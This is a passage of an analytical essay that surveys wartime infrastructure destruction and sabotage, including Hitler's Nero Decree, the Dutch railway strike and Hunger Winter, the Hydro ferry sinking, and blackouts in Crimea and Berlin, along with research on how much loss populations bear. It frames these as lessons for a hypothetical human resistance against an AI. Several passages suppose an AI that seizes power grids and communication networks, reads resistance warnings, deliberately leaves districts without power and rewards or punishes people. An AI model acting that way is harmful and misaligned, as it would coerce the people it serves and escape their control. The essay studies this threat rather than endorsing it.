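The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* lists the railways, bridges, docks, public utilities, factories and mines that would have been destroyed. Because they served a modern industrial country, this case is the closest of the four to the infrastructure a resistance might consider disabling.

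Hitler's stated reason was military. He wrote that Germany could not expect to reuse these installations after recapturing lost territory, even if it had only disabled them temporarily, because the enemy would destroy everything while retreating. His reasoning depended on Germany winning the territory back, which was no longer realistic.

Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, described a different motive in a letter to him dated 29 March. Speer wrote that Hitler had told him on the evening of 18 March that if the war was lost, the nation was lost too, and that there was no need to consider what people would require for even a primitive existence. By Speer's account, Hitler also said that the German people had proved the weaker and that the best of them were already dead. This would make the order a punishment, which is how German History in Documents and Images interprets it. The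 letter was later an exhibit in Speer's own defence at the Nuremberg war crimes trial, but the order is extreme even without his account of the motive.

### Who refused, and how

In a memorandum of 15 March, Speer had already proposed that the army paralyse industry in the west without permanently destroying it, so that the population would keep the bare means of survival. Hitler's remark about installations that were only temporarily paralysed looks like a reply to Speer.

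At the end of March, Hitler gave Speer authority over how to carry out the order, although, according to The National WWII Museum, Hitler realised that Speer would almost certainly obstruct it. Speer then issued detailed instructions that allowed local authorities to disable factories and bridges without blowing them up (Tooze, 2006, *The Wages of Destruction*). Germany could therefore deny the enemy immediate use of a plant and still have it a year later.

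What happened next depended on local people. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the industrialists Albert Vögler and Walter Rohland argued with army commanders over one of the most important bridges. They agreed that soldiers would make it impassable but leave the power, water and gas lines intact. Government officials were already planning for life after defeat. One drew up an emergency programme to make farm equipment, and another tried to fill Berlin's granaries so that people there could eat until the next harvest.

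Not all of these men acted out of concern for the public. Industrialists who saved their works also saved their own property and positions, and officials knew the Allies would soon judge them. The people who needed the water and gas benefited whatever the motive.

The order killed few people compared with what it might have done, and there is no established death toll. But retreating troops did kill German civilians in demolitions. At Strehla on the Elbe in April, soldiers fleeing the Red Army blew up a makeshift bridge while hundreds of refugees were crossing it, and Tooze writes that as many as 400 may have died. He also describes how Allied bombing cut the Ruhr's coal off from the rest of the country, leaving Germans without enough coal for three winters. If the order had been carried out, they would have faced those winters with fewer mines, railways and power stations left to repair.

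### What historians have corrected

For decades, most people knew this story from Speer. His memoirs, published in 1969 and translated into more than 20 languages, presented him as the decent technocrat who had saved Germany's industry. Kremer (2017), in *Autobiographie als Apologie*, analyses them as self-justification and notes that historians stopped relying on Speer's version only about 30 years after his death. Roy (2016), in *The Making of a Gentleman Nazi*, writes that Speer later manipulated the account of parts of his career, including his resistance to the Nero Decree.

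The most damaging correction is a second memorandum, which Speer gave Hitler on 18 March, three days after the first. In it he proposed massing every available soldier along the rivers to defend the remaining territory to the last man, hoping that a few more weeks of fighting might win the enemy's respect. About 1.4 million German soldiers died in the first five months of 1945. Speer wanted to preserve the factories, but he was willing to sacrifice a great many lives to prolong the war. Earlier that year he had also asked for control of all transport, so that arms production would keep priority over civilians fleeing the Red Army.

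Speer also defied Hitler less openly than he suggested. There is no reliable record of their meeting on 29 and 30 March, but the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, noted in his diary that Speer had "given in". Tooze concludes that Speer objected to the order, but not to Hitler's face. Speer later claimed that he confessed his disobedience at their last meeting in April, a claim the historian Richard Evans called "pure invention".

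Speer also had more help than his account suggests. Hitler softened the order on 30 March and again on 7 April, according to Mahnmal Koblenz (2020), which attributes this mainly to Speer's lobbying. In many places the Allies arrived before anybody could carry it out. Tooze credits the American advance with saving whatever had survived the bombing in the Ruhr. Speer's instructions did matter, because they gave local officials written permission to do less than Hitler wanted. But the order failed because many people declined to carry it out and there was no time left to force them.

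The officials could refuse the order partly because Hitler was losing authority. The historian Ian Kershaw treats the order's failure as the first obvious sign of this. A year earlier, the same officials might have obeyed. They also expected Germans to go on living after the defeat, at least under the Western Allies, and to need electricity and coal. People who believed that an AI meant to kill everyone would have no such reason to save a power station. If they instead expected it to rule them and keep them alive, many might reason as the Ruhr industrialists did, and a resistance's own engineers might refuse to cooperate.

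### What the cases have in common

| | Portugal 1810–11 | Yellow River 1938 | Soviet Union 1941 | Germany 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Wellington, over one governor's objections | Chiang Kai-shek | Stalin | Hitler, with obstruction from below |
| Warning | Yes, people had to destroy their own food | Only near the breach | Public call to scorch the earth, reportedly none before the dam | Orders to evacuate |
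| Deaths | Perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 | 400,000 to 893,000 | Thousands to 100,000 at the dam, no total for the retreat | No total, up to 400 at one bridge |
| Share of population | About 1.5% of the country | 2.1% to 4.6% of the affected counties | Unknown | Unknown |
| Effect on the enemy | Helped force a retreat | Delayed the fall of Wuhan by months | Some weeks' delay at most | Little or none |
| Loyalty afterwards | Alliance held | Communists gained recruits in the flooded area | Hidden by German brutality | Officials and industrialists disobeyed |

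The leaders who ordered these policies rarely went hungry themselves. Chiang was in Wuhan, Stalin was in Moscow, and Wellington could rely on ships. None of the affected populations could vote on the policies, and elected leaders might have weighed the harm differently.

Warning civilians was difficult wherever surprise was important. The Chinese government could not warn millions of farmers without also warning the Japanese. A resistance might find it even harder, because an AI that ran the telephone and data networks could read any warning sent over them. The resistance would have to choose between telling people to store water and keeping its plan secret.

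Destruction also worked best where the enemy depended on what the defenders destroyed. Masséna's soldiers could not eat without local food, whereas the Japanese could use another route and the Germans could repair a power station. None of these acts defeated an enemy by itself, and at best they gained time, which the defenders needed other resources to use.

Those resources came from land the enemy had not reached. Wellington had Lisbon and the sea, the Chinese government had the mountains of the south-west, and the Soviet Union had the Urals and the land beyond. Armies and some of the refugees could retreat there, and local factories and farms could supply the next stage of the war. Germany in March 1945 had almost no such territory left, so its people would have had to live in whatever ruins the order created. A worldwide resistance to AI would be in much the same position, with no unconquered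 territory to supply food or shelter refugees.

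## What have resistance movements done when they shared infrastructure with an occupier?

Governments that scorched their own land could usually retreat, but a resistance movement lives among the enemy and often depends on the same railways, ports and power stations. The closest historical case to the dilemma of a resistance under AI is the Dutch railway strike of 1944–45. To hinder the German army, the Dutch government in exile asked railway workers to stop the trains, but those trains also carried food and coal to the cities. About 20,000 people died in the famine that followed, and historians still disagree about how much the strike was to blame.

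### An order from London

By September 1944 the Allies had liberated Brussels and Antwerp, and many Dutch people expected to be free within days. On 17 September Allied airborne troops landed to capture the bridges leading to Arnhem in Operation Market Garden. That evening the Dutch government in London broadcast a call for a national railway strike. According to Anne Frank House's *Hunger winter*, 30,000 railway workers stopped work. Everybody expected the strike to last a few weeks at most, but it continued until the Germans surrendered in May 1945.

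Ministers hardly discussed the strike order before they gave it, although the announcement the war minister dictated said that the government had decided "after mature deliberation". Fock (1955), who had headed the government's intelligence bureau in London, recalled that the Allied headquarters had been planning the strike since early September. For fear of leaks, the headquarters forbade the Dutch officers who knew of the plan to tell their ministers. Fock reached the prime minister, Pieter Gerbrandy, at about noon on the 17th, and Gerbrandy agreed at once. The war minister doubted that a strike was necessary, and gave way only after the BBC had announced the landings and Fock had made clear that the Allies would call the strike themselves if he refused.

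Gerbrandy remembered making the decision himself, quickly but after years of thinking about a strike. Whichever account is right, nobody seems to have worked out how people in the cities would get food if the operation at Arnhem failed. Willem Albarda, the minister responsible for transport, learned of the strike too late to change anything. Fock also wrote that several people in the occupied Netherlands had warned against a strike that September.

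The Dutch railways had cooperated with the Germans for four years before the strike of 1944, and their trains had taken Jews, Roma, Sinti and forced labourers towards the camps. Some people had suggested a strike in 1943, partly because of the deportation of Jews, but the government never encouraged it. About three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews died. *Beladen transport* (Savenije and Vastenhout, 2022) describes how the 1944 strike later became the basis of a heroic story about the railways, which left little room for those victims. Keeping infrastructure running can also lead to deaths when the occupier is using it to kill people. An earlier strike might not have saved the victims, though, because the Germans could have run the deportation trains with their own staff, as they did with their military trains in 1944.

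### The German response

The Germans retaliated against the railway strike within days. The historian Ingrid de Zwarte (2021) describes their response in *Prevenir los disturbios y las enfermedades*, using Dutch, German and Allied archives. The Germans told the railway's board that they would arrest the strikers' families and burn their houses unless the men returned to work within a week. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ran the German civil administration, threatened to cut off food to the western cities, and the German-controlled press agency warned of a "self-imposed famine". The army wrecked the port of Amsterdam and three kilometres of quays in Rotterdam, and sank large ships to block both harbours.

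Seyss-Inquart's staff pressed Hans Max Hirschfeld and Stephanus Louwes, the two Dutch officials in charge of the food supply, to get the strike called off. They refused, arguing that Allied bombing would have stopped most trains anyway, that the Allies had called the strike and should be the ones to end it, and that they would lose all authority if they opposed it. On 27 September Seyss-Inquart banned food shipments from the north-eastern farming provinces to the west. The army seized boats, fuel and food, and shut down the post, telegraph and telephone services.

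Friedrich Christiansen, the German military commander in the Netherlands, was fighting the Allies in the south of the country and feared that hunger would cause riots and disease behind his lines. Under pressure from the army, Seyss-Inquart eased the ban on 16 October and lifted it on 8 November, before the shortages had become a full famine. From December his officials helped the Dutch reorganise food transport. The Dutch had some protection because the occupier needed a quiet population, but an AI that had no use for people would not have that reason to relent.

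### Why London kept the strike going

The last Allied troops withdrew from Arnhem on 25 September, which removed most of the strike's military purpose. Three days later Albarda asked the cabinet whether the strike should end. The war minister answered that the cabinet should ask Allied headquarters whether the strike was still useful, because headquarters had ordered it. According to de Zwarte, the Allies replied that railway workers in the west could go back to work, but that the strike had to continue east of a line between Arnhem and Apeldoorn.

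The ministers thought a partial return was almost impossible. Seyss-Inquart had said he would not prosecute strikers, but they did not believe him and, with good reason, feared further reprisals. On 1 October Christiansen ordered a raid on Putten, where the local resistance had attacked a German vehicle. The Germans sent 601 men from Putten to the Neuengamme concentration camp, and only 49 survived. The next day the government in London called on the railway workers to continue the strike. Van Assche (2019) writes in *When the Netherlands Was Suffering Through the Hunger Winter* that the government fully understood the difficulties this would cause.

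Accepting the Allied offer might not have helped much. The west needed food from the north-east, and much of the route lay in the area where the strike had to continue.

The same distrust damaged the food supply directly. In October Dutch and German officials recruited men to harvest potatoes in the north-east, and the Germans released about 7,000 forced labourers to help. On 19 October London warned over the radio that this was a trick to capture workers and break the strike. Hardly anyone volunteered after that, and two-thirds of those who had already signed up withdrew. Some resistance groups later admitted that they might have misjudged the plan. But three days after the embargo ended, the German army rounded up 52,000 men in Rotterdam and Schiedam and sent almost all of them to Germany. The raids also hurt the food supply, because many boatmen went into hiding and some farmers held back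 their produce.

A strike is one of the most reversible ways to disable infrastructure. The railway workers had destroyed nothing, and in principle a single broadcast could have sent them back to work. But the trains stood idle for more than seven months because the two sides could not agree on terms that either would trust. A resistance that switched off an AI-run system without damaging it might find it just as hard to restart the system while the AI was still in control.

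### The Hunger Winter

The famine was worst in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. Official rations in the west fell below 750 kilocalories a day by the end of November, to about 500 in January (de Zwarte, Ekamper and Lumey, *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47*, 2023), and below 370 just before the German surrender (de Zwarte, *Introduction* to her book on the famine, 2020). Föcking's range of 400 to 800, in *The Dutch Hunger Winter 1944-45*, fits most of the winter but is too high for the last weeks. Before the war, a manual labourer ate about 3,260 kilocalories a day.

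People were cold as well as hungry. The authorities cut off gas and electricity to homes in October and November to save fuel for essential services. By March there was hardly enough fuel to run the pumping stations and soup kitchens. Families burned furniture, cut down trees illegally and stole the wooden blocks from between the tram rails.

De Zwarte estimates that the Dutch famine killed about 20,000 of the 2.6 million people it affected, or nearly 0.8%. Van Assche puts the deaths at about 22,000. De Zwarte and colleagues also cite an estimate of 23,000 excess deaths in the six largest western cities between September 1944 and July 1945, most of them probably from hunger and related causes, and another 12,500 in the rural west. The lowest estimate, 20,000, works out to about four deaths per 100,000 people per day over six months. That is nearly twice the highest central estimate of the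 death rate in modern blackouts, during which food kept arriving.

Even so, the famine killed fewer people than such low rations would suggest, largely because local committees, churches and companies found food and shared it out. School soup kitchens gave between a third and a half of schoolchildren in the cities at least three extra meals a week, and more than 40,000 children went to live with foster families in the north-east. Cox, in *The Hunger Winter*, a review of de Zwarte's book, reports that 62% of Amsterdam families sent someone to the countryside for food, making about 14 trips on average and bringing back about 42 kilograms each time. Much of this relied on farms that people could reach by bicycle or on foot.

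Help from abroad came late. Sweden offered food in October, but the first shipment had to wait until the Allies and the Germans agreed in January on who would distribute it. Red Cross shipments between February and April delivered about five kilograms of food per person. The Allied airdrops began only on 29 April, and Cox notes that they did little to relieve the hunger. The famine ended after the liberation, when the Allies could bring in large amounts of food.

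### How much of the famine did the strike cause?

For decades after the war, most historians held the Germans responsible for the famine. Wals (2021), in *Ingrid de Zwarte*, another review of the book, explains that Dutch historians later put more of the blame on the government in London, which had called the strike when the food supply was already breaking down. Some argued that the government gained little or nothing from the strike and caused a humanitarian disaster. De Zwarte rejects both accounts. She agrees that there would have been no famine without the war and the occupation, but she attributes it to a series of German, Dutch and Allied decisions, and says the weather made it worse.

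| Cause | Period | Effect on the west |
|---|---|---|
| Front line | From September 1944 | Cut off three food-producing provinces and the country's only coal mines |
| Railway strike | 17 September 1944 to May 1945 | Stopped trains that had carried about 60% of coal and a similar share of perishable food |
| German embargo | 27 September to 8 November 1944, eased from 16 October | Stopped food shipments from the north-east |
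| German requisitions and raids | From September 1944 | Removed boats, fuel, food and workers |
| Frost | 23 December 1944 to 30 January 1945 | Froze most waterways |
| Allied advance in the north-east | April 1945 | Cut off the remaining food-producing provinces |

De Zwarte doesn't assign a share of the deaths to each cause, because the causes made one another worse. Losing the railways would have mattered less if the canals had stayed open, for example. But her food figures allow a rough comparison of some causes. A central shipping company that Dutch officials set up in December moved 170,000 tonnes of food in 25 weeks. At that pace, a complete six-week embargo would have held back about 41,000 tonnes, or nearly ten kilograms for each of the 4.3 million people in the west. Between the end of October and the end of February, the Germans took about 78,000 tonnes of potatoes out of the Netherlands.

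By this measure, the Germans took almost twice as much food as the embargo held back. The comparison is crude, because boats might have moved more food in the autumn than they did in winter, and some of the potatoes might not have reached the western cities anyway. But the first 28,000 tonnes crossed the border in 1,931 railway wagons, so the Germans had trains to take potatoes out of the country while the strike stopped the trains that could have taken them to Amsterdam.

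The effect of the strike itself is harder to estimate. It probably did most harm during the frost, when boats could not move but trains might still have run. Rations fell to about 500 kilocalories a day that month, and more people died of hunger. But trains needed coal, which was scarce once the front line had cut off the mines, and the Allies were bombing the railways. If the Dutch staff had stayed at work, the Germans might also have made them carry more food to Germany. We can reasonably conclude that the strike made the famine worse, but not that it caused all 20,000 deaths.

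The embargo makes the strike's share in the famine larger in one sense, because Seyss-Inquart imposed it to punish the strike. At his Nuremberg trial, he said that he had meant the embargo only as a temporary measure to end the strike, and that the real problem was the army's seizure of boats. The judges dropped the charge that he was responsible for the famine but sentenced him to death for other crimes. The Germans were morally responsible for their reprisals, but a resistance that wants to know how many people its action will kill has to include deaths from the reprisals it can foresee.

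There is much less evidence about how much the strike hampered the Germans. According to de Zwarte, it was already having very little effect on their transport by the end of September. Anne Frank House says the Germans used their own trains to supply themselves without trouble. The Auckland Star's *RESISTANCE* (December 1944) quoted a tribute crediting the strikers with helping the Allies in the fighting along the Maas, at great sacrifice, but this was wartime praise without supporting figures. Savenije and Vastenhout point out that nobody has made a thorough academic study of the wartime railways since 1960. NIOD, the Dutch institute for war studies, has been running a new one since 2024 that includes the strike. It may find a larger military effect in the first week, when the outcome at Arnhem was still uncertain, but it is unlikely to find one that justified continuing the strike through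 the winter.

### The ferry Hydro

In February 1944, the Germans were moving a stock of heavy water, which they wanted for nuclear research, from a plant at Rjukan in Norway to Germany. It had to cross Lake Tinn on the Hydro, a ferry that also carried local passengers. Members of the Norwegian resistance asked London whether destroying the cargo was worth the civilian deaths and the likely reprisals, and London told them to go ahead. The resistance chose a Sunday crossing because fewer people would be on board. They could not warn the passengers without alerting the Germans.

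The ferry sank on 20 February and 18 people died, 14 of them Norwegians. Historians now know that Germany was nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, and the heavy water on board was too little to run a reactor. In hindsight, those deaths probably achieved very little. The saboteurs could not have known this, and a German bomb might have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

Sinking the Hydro also put a limited number of people at risk, and the resistance could estimate the deaths from the number of passengers. Nobody's food or heating depended on heavy water, which the Germans could not easily replace. The deaths from the Dutch strike had no such limit and depended on the weather, the course of the war and decisions the Germans had not yet made.

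### Protecting what the enemy wanted to destroy

Late in the war, several resistance movements tried to save infrastructure from the Germans, and some people involved had earlier worked on sabotage. Leif Tronstad, a Norwegian chemist, had helped from London to plan the attacks on heavy-water production. In October 1944 he parachuted into Norway to lead an operation to protect power stations and industry from German demolition. He was killed in March 1945, but the German forces in Norway surrendered two months later without carrying out the destruction he had feared.

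In Belgium, resistance fighters helped British troops capture the port of Antwerp almost intact on 4 September 1944. The Germans still held the river approaches, so the Allies could not use the port at first. The first convoy unloaded there on 28 November. In April 1945, partisans in the Italian city of Genoa forced the German commander to surrender before his troops could destroy the harbour. Workers elsewhere in northern Italy guarded factories and power stations.

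Like the officials who obstructed Hitler's order in Germany, these groups expected the war to end soon and wanted the ports and power stations intact afterwards. A resistance that expected a long occupation would have less reason to save them for later, but its people would still need them every day. The best time to disable a system may therefore be only months from the best time to protect it, and people can easily misjudge how soon a war will end, as the Dutch did in September 1944.

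### Crimea, 2015

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, but the peninsula still got most of its electricity from the Ukrainian mainland. Crimean Tatar and Ukrainian nationalist activists began blockading Crimea in September 2015, demanding among other things that Russia release political prisoners. In November saboteurs cut the power lines from the mainland, and activists then delayed the repairs. Almost two million people lost their normal supply. The Russian authorities declared a state of emergency, rationed electricity and relied on local power stations and generators.

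The blackout gave the activists control over Crimea's electricity only briefly. Russia was already laying cables from its own territory, and the first began to supply the peninsula on 2 December. Ukraine restored one of its lines a few days later, but by the following May Russia had laid enough cables for Crimea to do without Ukrainian power. Crimeans who disliked Russian rule had endured the same cuts as those who supported it.

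There is little sign that the blackout turned residents against Russia. At the end of December the Russian state pollster VTsIOM asked them whether they would accept a new electricity contract that described Crimea as part of Ukraine. About 93% said no, and a similar share said they would put up with temporary shortages. This is weak evidence, because the government requested the poll and Russian law made it risky to call for Crimea's return to Ukraine. Surveys that the political geographers John O'Loughlin and Gerard Toal helped to organise in December 2014 and December 2019 are more useful. Both found that more than 80% of residents supported joining Russia. They were five years apart, so they can't isolate the blackout's effect, and some people may have hidden their views.

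### Berlin, 2026

In January 2026, sabotage cut off power to about 45,000 households and 74 care homes in Berlin. A far-left group calling itself the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility in a letter that the police considered genuine. The group had no occupier to resist, but its letter explained the sabotage by attacking the fossil-fuel industry and the growing energy demand of AI and its data centres.

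The group wrote that it was targeting the energy industry and had not set out to cut off the public's electricity. It apologised to less wealthy residents but expressed little sympathy for the owners of villas in the area. This is a poor justification, because a household's wealth doesn't show whether anyone in it needs a ventilator, and people in care homes had no say in how much electricity AI companies use. A local outage also could not have noticeably affected AI, which runs in data centres around the world.

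Politicians of most parties condemned the attack, and federal prosecutors took over the investigation, treating the attack as suspected terrorism. At the end of January the German parliament passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to protect it better. Residents were angry with the attackers but also criticised the city's slow and confusing response. The mayor, Kai Wegner, came under particular pressure after admitting he had played tennis on the first day. Neighbours and volunteers took in people whose homes were cold. None of these reactions suggests that the sabotage won much support for the group's views on AI.

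No one has established that the outage killed anyone, but the affected population was small enough that a few deaths could have gone unnoticed. At the rates seen in other outages, four days without power would cause between two and nine excess deaths among 100,000 people, about a dozen of whom would die over four days anyway.

### Who gets the power back first

The Dutch strike did so much harm partly because the Germans could replace what they had lost and the Dutch could not. The Germans had their own railway staff and could seize boats and fuel. They could also withdraw services the strikers had not disrupted, such as food shipping and the telephone. A forecast of the harm based only on the food and coal carried by the cancelled trains would have been too low, because it would have left out the embargo and the port demolitions.

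The other cases fit this pattern only in part. In Crimea the Russian government restored the supply for everybody, and the main result was that the activists lost their influence over it. In Norway sinking one ferry could achieve its aim because the Germans could not replace the heavy water quickly. The Dutch embargo ended early because hunger in the cities was dangerous for the Germans too.

An AI that ran the power grid would be in a stronger position than the Germans were in 1944. It could decide which lines to repair first and which customers to reconnect, and it might not need to bring in staff from abroad. People could lose their water and heating for weeks while data centres were running again within hours. To deter further sabotage, the AI could also leave a district without power after the repairs were complete, and residents might have no way of knowing that the outage was deliberate.

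## How much loss will a population bear before it gives up?

A resistance that cut off its own side's electricity would need people to endure the consequences until the sabotage worked. Researchers use the term "cost tolerance" for the loss a population or movement will accept before it stops fighting. If this limit were roughly the same in every society, a resistance could compare it with the deaths it expected to cause and judge in advance whether people would hold out. Analysts have looked for a common limit since the Second World War and have not found one.

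### The search for a breaking point

In July 1945 the physicist William Shockley, who was advising the US War Department, proposed checking whether nations give up at about the same level of loss as soldiers in battle do. He reasoned that if they did, the United States would probably have to kill at least five to ten million Japanese to win. Japan surrendered the following month, after losing about three million people in the whole war.

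Klingberg (1966), in *Predicting the termination of war*, compared the casualties armies took before breaking off a battle with the population losses their countries took before ending the war. He found no significant relationship between the two in short, limited wars, according to Hammerman (1982), in *Conventional Attrition and Battle Termination Criteria*. All-out wars looked more consistent. For the losing side in three of them, Klingberg divided the army's percentage casualties in battle by the country's percentage loss of population and got ratios ranging from 4.0 for the Confederacy in the American Civil War to 5.8 for Germany in the First World War.

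Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and even this range of ratios is too wide to be useful. Suppose a country's army usually broke off battles after losing 20% of its strength. At a ratio of 4.0, the country would give up after losing 5% of its people, and at 5.8, after losing 3.4%. In a country of 340 million, that is a difference of more than five million people.

Hammerman compared the endings of 13 twentieth-century wars and found no significant link between their endings and the level of casualties. She also explains that battles are a poor guide to wars because a battle stops when one side achieves or abandons its aim, whereas both sides have to agree to end a war. In early 1918 Russia's new Bolshevik government declared that it would stop fighting, and Germany attacked again. A population can therefore reach its limit and still be unable to stop its losses, which could easily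 happen to people fighting an AI that would not agree to a settlement.

Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, asked how much a side's willingness to suffer helps it win. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, quotes Rosen's main result, from a study of 40 international wars. When one side was stronger and the other was more willing to suffer, the odds of winning favored the stronger side by about 60 to 40. Even if all 40 wars had matched opponents of this kind, chance alone could move that 60% between about 45% and 75%, so the result is only weak evidence that strength matters more than willingness to suffer. Losses are also a flawed measure of that willingness, because they don't show how much more a country that won early would have borne.

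Mueller asked why the American strategy in Vietnam had failed. The strategy relied on the Communists giving up once their losses were high enough, which seemed reasonable because they could have stopped fighting in the south and kept their state in the north. The official American estimate was about 950,000 Communist battle deaths between 1965 and 1974. Mueller thought this was much too high, since officers had reasons to exaggerate, and settled on 500,000 to 600,000. That was 2.5% to 3% of a population of 20 million, counting North Vietnam's 16 million people and some sympathisers in the south. He compared this share with published estimates for 100 international wars since 1816, and found that very few of the hundreds of countries involved had lost even 2% of their people in battle.

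The table gives some of his figures. The American one divides his count of 46,498 deaths by a population of about 194 million.

| Side and war | Battle deaths, share of prewar population | How the war ended for it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay, Chaco War | 5.6% | Won |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% | Won |
| Germany, Second World War | 4.4% | Fought until conquered |
| France, First World War | 3.3% | Won |
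| Bolivia, Chaco War | 3.2% | Lost |
| Vietnamese Communists | 2.5% to 3% | Won |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% | Sought an armistice |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% | Surrendered |
| China and North Korea, Korean War | Under 0.2% | Accepted a compromise |
| United States, Vietnam War | 0.02% | Withdrew |

There is no visible threshold in these cases. Countries that gave up had lost between 0.02% and 3.2% of their population, and several that kept fighting had lost more. In Vietnam, the United States gave up after losing about one-hundredth the share of its population that its enemy had lost.

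Mueller's number is uncertain. If he had counted the whole population of Vietnam, about 30 million, the share would have been 2% or less. But the Vietnamese government said in 1995 that 1.1 million of its side's fighters had died, which is 5.5% of the 20 million people he counted. If the government's figure is right, his conclusion is stronger, because the Communists bore twice the loss he thought extraordinary without giving up. He guessed that their limit might have been 4% or 5%, or close to extermination.

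Richard Betts, in a reply published with Mueller's article, argued that Mueller had underestimated what the war meant to the Communists. They saw the south as part of their own country and would rather keep fighting forever than lose, while the American public came to prefer defeat to endless war. If Betts is right, how much loss people will bear depends mainly on what they think they will lose by stopping, so people who expected an AI to keep them alive and comfortable might stop very early, as the Americans did.

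All these figures also count soldiers, while a blackout mostly kills old people, the sick and infants. At the rates seen in real outages, 0.4% of a population would die in a year. Some countries have lost several times that share, but those who died were largely young men in uniform. A similar table for civilians would be hard to draw up. Helmbold (1996), in *Personnel Attrition Rates in Historical Land Combat Operations*, reviewed the data for the US Army and found little trustworthy information on noncombatant deaths.

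### What bombing did to morale

Attacks on cities come closer to the resistance's problem, because they kill civilians and destroy the services civilians use. The US government's Strategic Bombing Survey, set up in 1944, interviewed thousands of German and Japanese civilians soon after their countries surrendered. The Germans had become depressed, lost faith in their leaders and stopped expecting to win, but they kept working efficiently as long as they had the physical means. Morale was about as low in moderately bombed cities as in the most heavily bombed ones, which suggests that the extra destruction made little difference to it.

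In Japan, 64% of the people interviewed said that before the surrender they had come to feel personally unable to go on with the war. Most of them blamed air attacks, a quarter blamed shortages of food and other goods, and fewer than a tenth blamed military defeats. The interviewers represented the country that had just defeated them, which may have influenced their answers. Even if the figure is accurate, most of these people kept doing their jobs until the government surrendered, so they could be past their own limit for months with no effect on the war.

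In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape compared 33 air campaigns between 1917 and 1991. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians so that they or their government will give in, from denial, which stops the enemy's military plans from working. He concluded that denial sometimes succeeds and that punishment with conventional bombs almost never does. Light bombing tended to make people angry with the attacker, and heavy bombing left them too exhausted and too focused on survival to rebel. The 1991 bombing of Iraq fits this account, since the uprisings there began only after the army's defeat.

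Pape's method depends on his judgement of why each government gave in, usually when it faced several setbacks at once. His study also leaves out governments that conceded before any bombs fell. The later war over Kosovo is harder for him to explain. NATO attacked Serbia's electricity supply in May 1999, and President Slobodan Milošević accepted NATO's terms in June. Stephen Hosmer argued in a 2001 RAND study that the damage to civilian infrastructure and the fear of worse were important reasons for his decision. Others emphasise the loss of Russian support and the possibility of an invasion.

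A resistance should be wary of concluding from this research that people would endure similar losses for its cause. German and Japanese civilians kept working partly because their governments rationed food, organised shelter and punished defeatism, often brutally. If an AI were in control, a resistance would have no police force and perhaps no food to distribute. The AI might have both, so it could reward people who gave up and punish those who did not.

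### Ukraine's winters

Ukraine provides the best current evidence on whether people without reliable electricity and heating will continue a war. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) regularly asks Ukrainians by telephone, "How much longer are you ready to endure the war?" They can answer a few months to half a year, one year, or as long as necessary. Earlier in the full-scale war, more than 70% chose "as long as necessary", according to Bukvy's *Ukrainians show their stamina for war*. The table shows the share who gave that answer in later surveys.

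| KIIS survey | Ready to endure "as long as necessary" |
|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | 60% |
| September 2025 | 62% |
| November–December 2025 | 63% |
| Late January 2026 | 65% |
| Mid-February 2026 | 52% |
| Early March 2026 | 54% |
| April 2026 | 48% |
| July–August 2026 | 61% |
| Late October 2026 | 63% |
| 21 November–2 December 2026 | 55% |

The January survey took place while Russian attacks were cutting off power, heating and water in temperatures as low as −25°C, according to the German broadcaster DW. Support for enduring was slightly higher than before, and 88% thought the attacks were meant to force Ukraine to surrender. Re: Russia's *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable* (2026) explains this resilience by the widespread belief that Russia wants to destroy the Ukrainian nation and state, much as Betts explained North Vietnam's resilience.

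But within about three weeks the share had fallen by 13 points, according to UNN's *Every second Ukrainian is ready to endure the war* (2026). Markova's *Winter without electricity exhausted Ukrainians more than start of full-scale war* (2026) reports a separate survey that February, in which 51% of Ukrainians were emotionally exhausted, more than at the start of the full-scale invasion. The share willing to endure the war was lowest in April, after the worst of the cold. Hardship may therefore wear people down with a delay, so a survey during the first weeks of a blackout could make a resistance overconfident. The fall could also have other causes. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war* (2026) mentions the usual gloom of February and quotes the director of KIIS, who recalled a similar dip in early 2025. Both times, the share recovered within months.

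The latest fall, from 63% to 55%, is too large to be sampling error. Grushetskyi (2026), in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*, attributes it to Russian attacks on civilians, political events, and the cold and power cuts at the start of winter. Most of those who stopped saying "as long as necessary" seem to have become unsure rather than ready to stop, because the undecided share rose from 11–13% to 18%. In Kyiv, the share willing to endure fell from 76% to 63% and the undecided share rose from 7% to 22%, according to h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026). KIIS probably surveyed only about a hundred people there, so the size of that fall is very uncertain.

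People can be tired of a war and still reject the enemy's terms. In the latest survey, 61% rejected handing the whole of the Donbas region to Russia in return for security guarantees, the same share as in October. KIIS also asked in October what Ukraine should do if Russia tried to leave people without light, heat and sewerage in winter. According to Grushetskyi's *Російські удари по Україні, українські удари по російських НПЗ та довіра Президенту* (2026), 76% said that Ukraine should continue armed resistance, and 15% said that it should accept any Russian demands, even ones that looked like capitulation. The harsh wording of the second option probably led more people to choose resistance. In the east, where the fighting is closest, 58% chose to continue and 24% chose to accept the demands.

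The amount of hardship people call unbearable varies. In the November–December survey, 9% of Ukrainians said they could no longer bear their situation, according to *Готовность украинцев терпеть войну*. In a 2020 survey by another institute, before the full-scale invasion, 34% had said so. Differences in method may explain some of this gap, but people also seem to judge hardship by what they expect and what they think it is for.

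These surveys probably overstate what a whole population would bear. They leave out everyone who has gone abroad since February 2022, many of whom presumably left because they could not or would not endure the war. Ukraine's power cuts have also been mostly partial. People often have electricity for some hours a day, shops have food, and neighbouring countries send equipment and power. Nobody knows how Ukrainians would answer after a month without any of these.

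### Whom people blame

Ukrainians know that Russia is attacking their power stations. If a resistance movement caused a blackout itself, people might react quite differently to the same cold and hunger.

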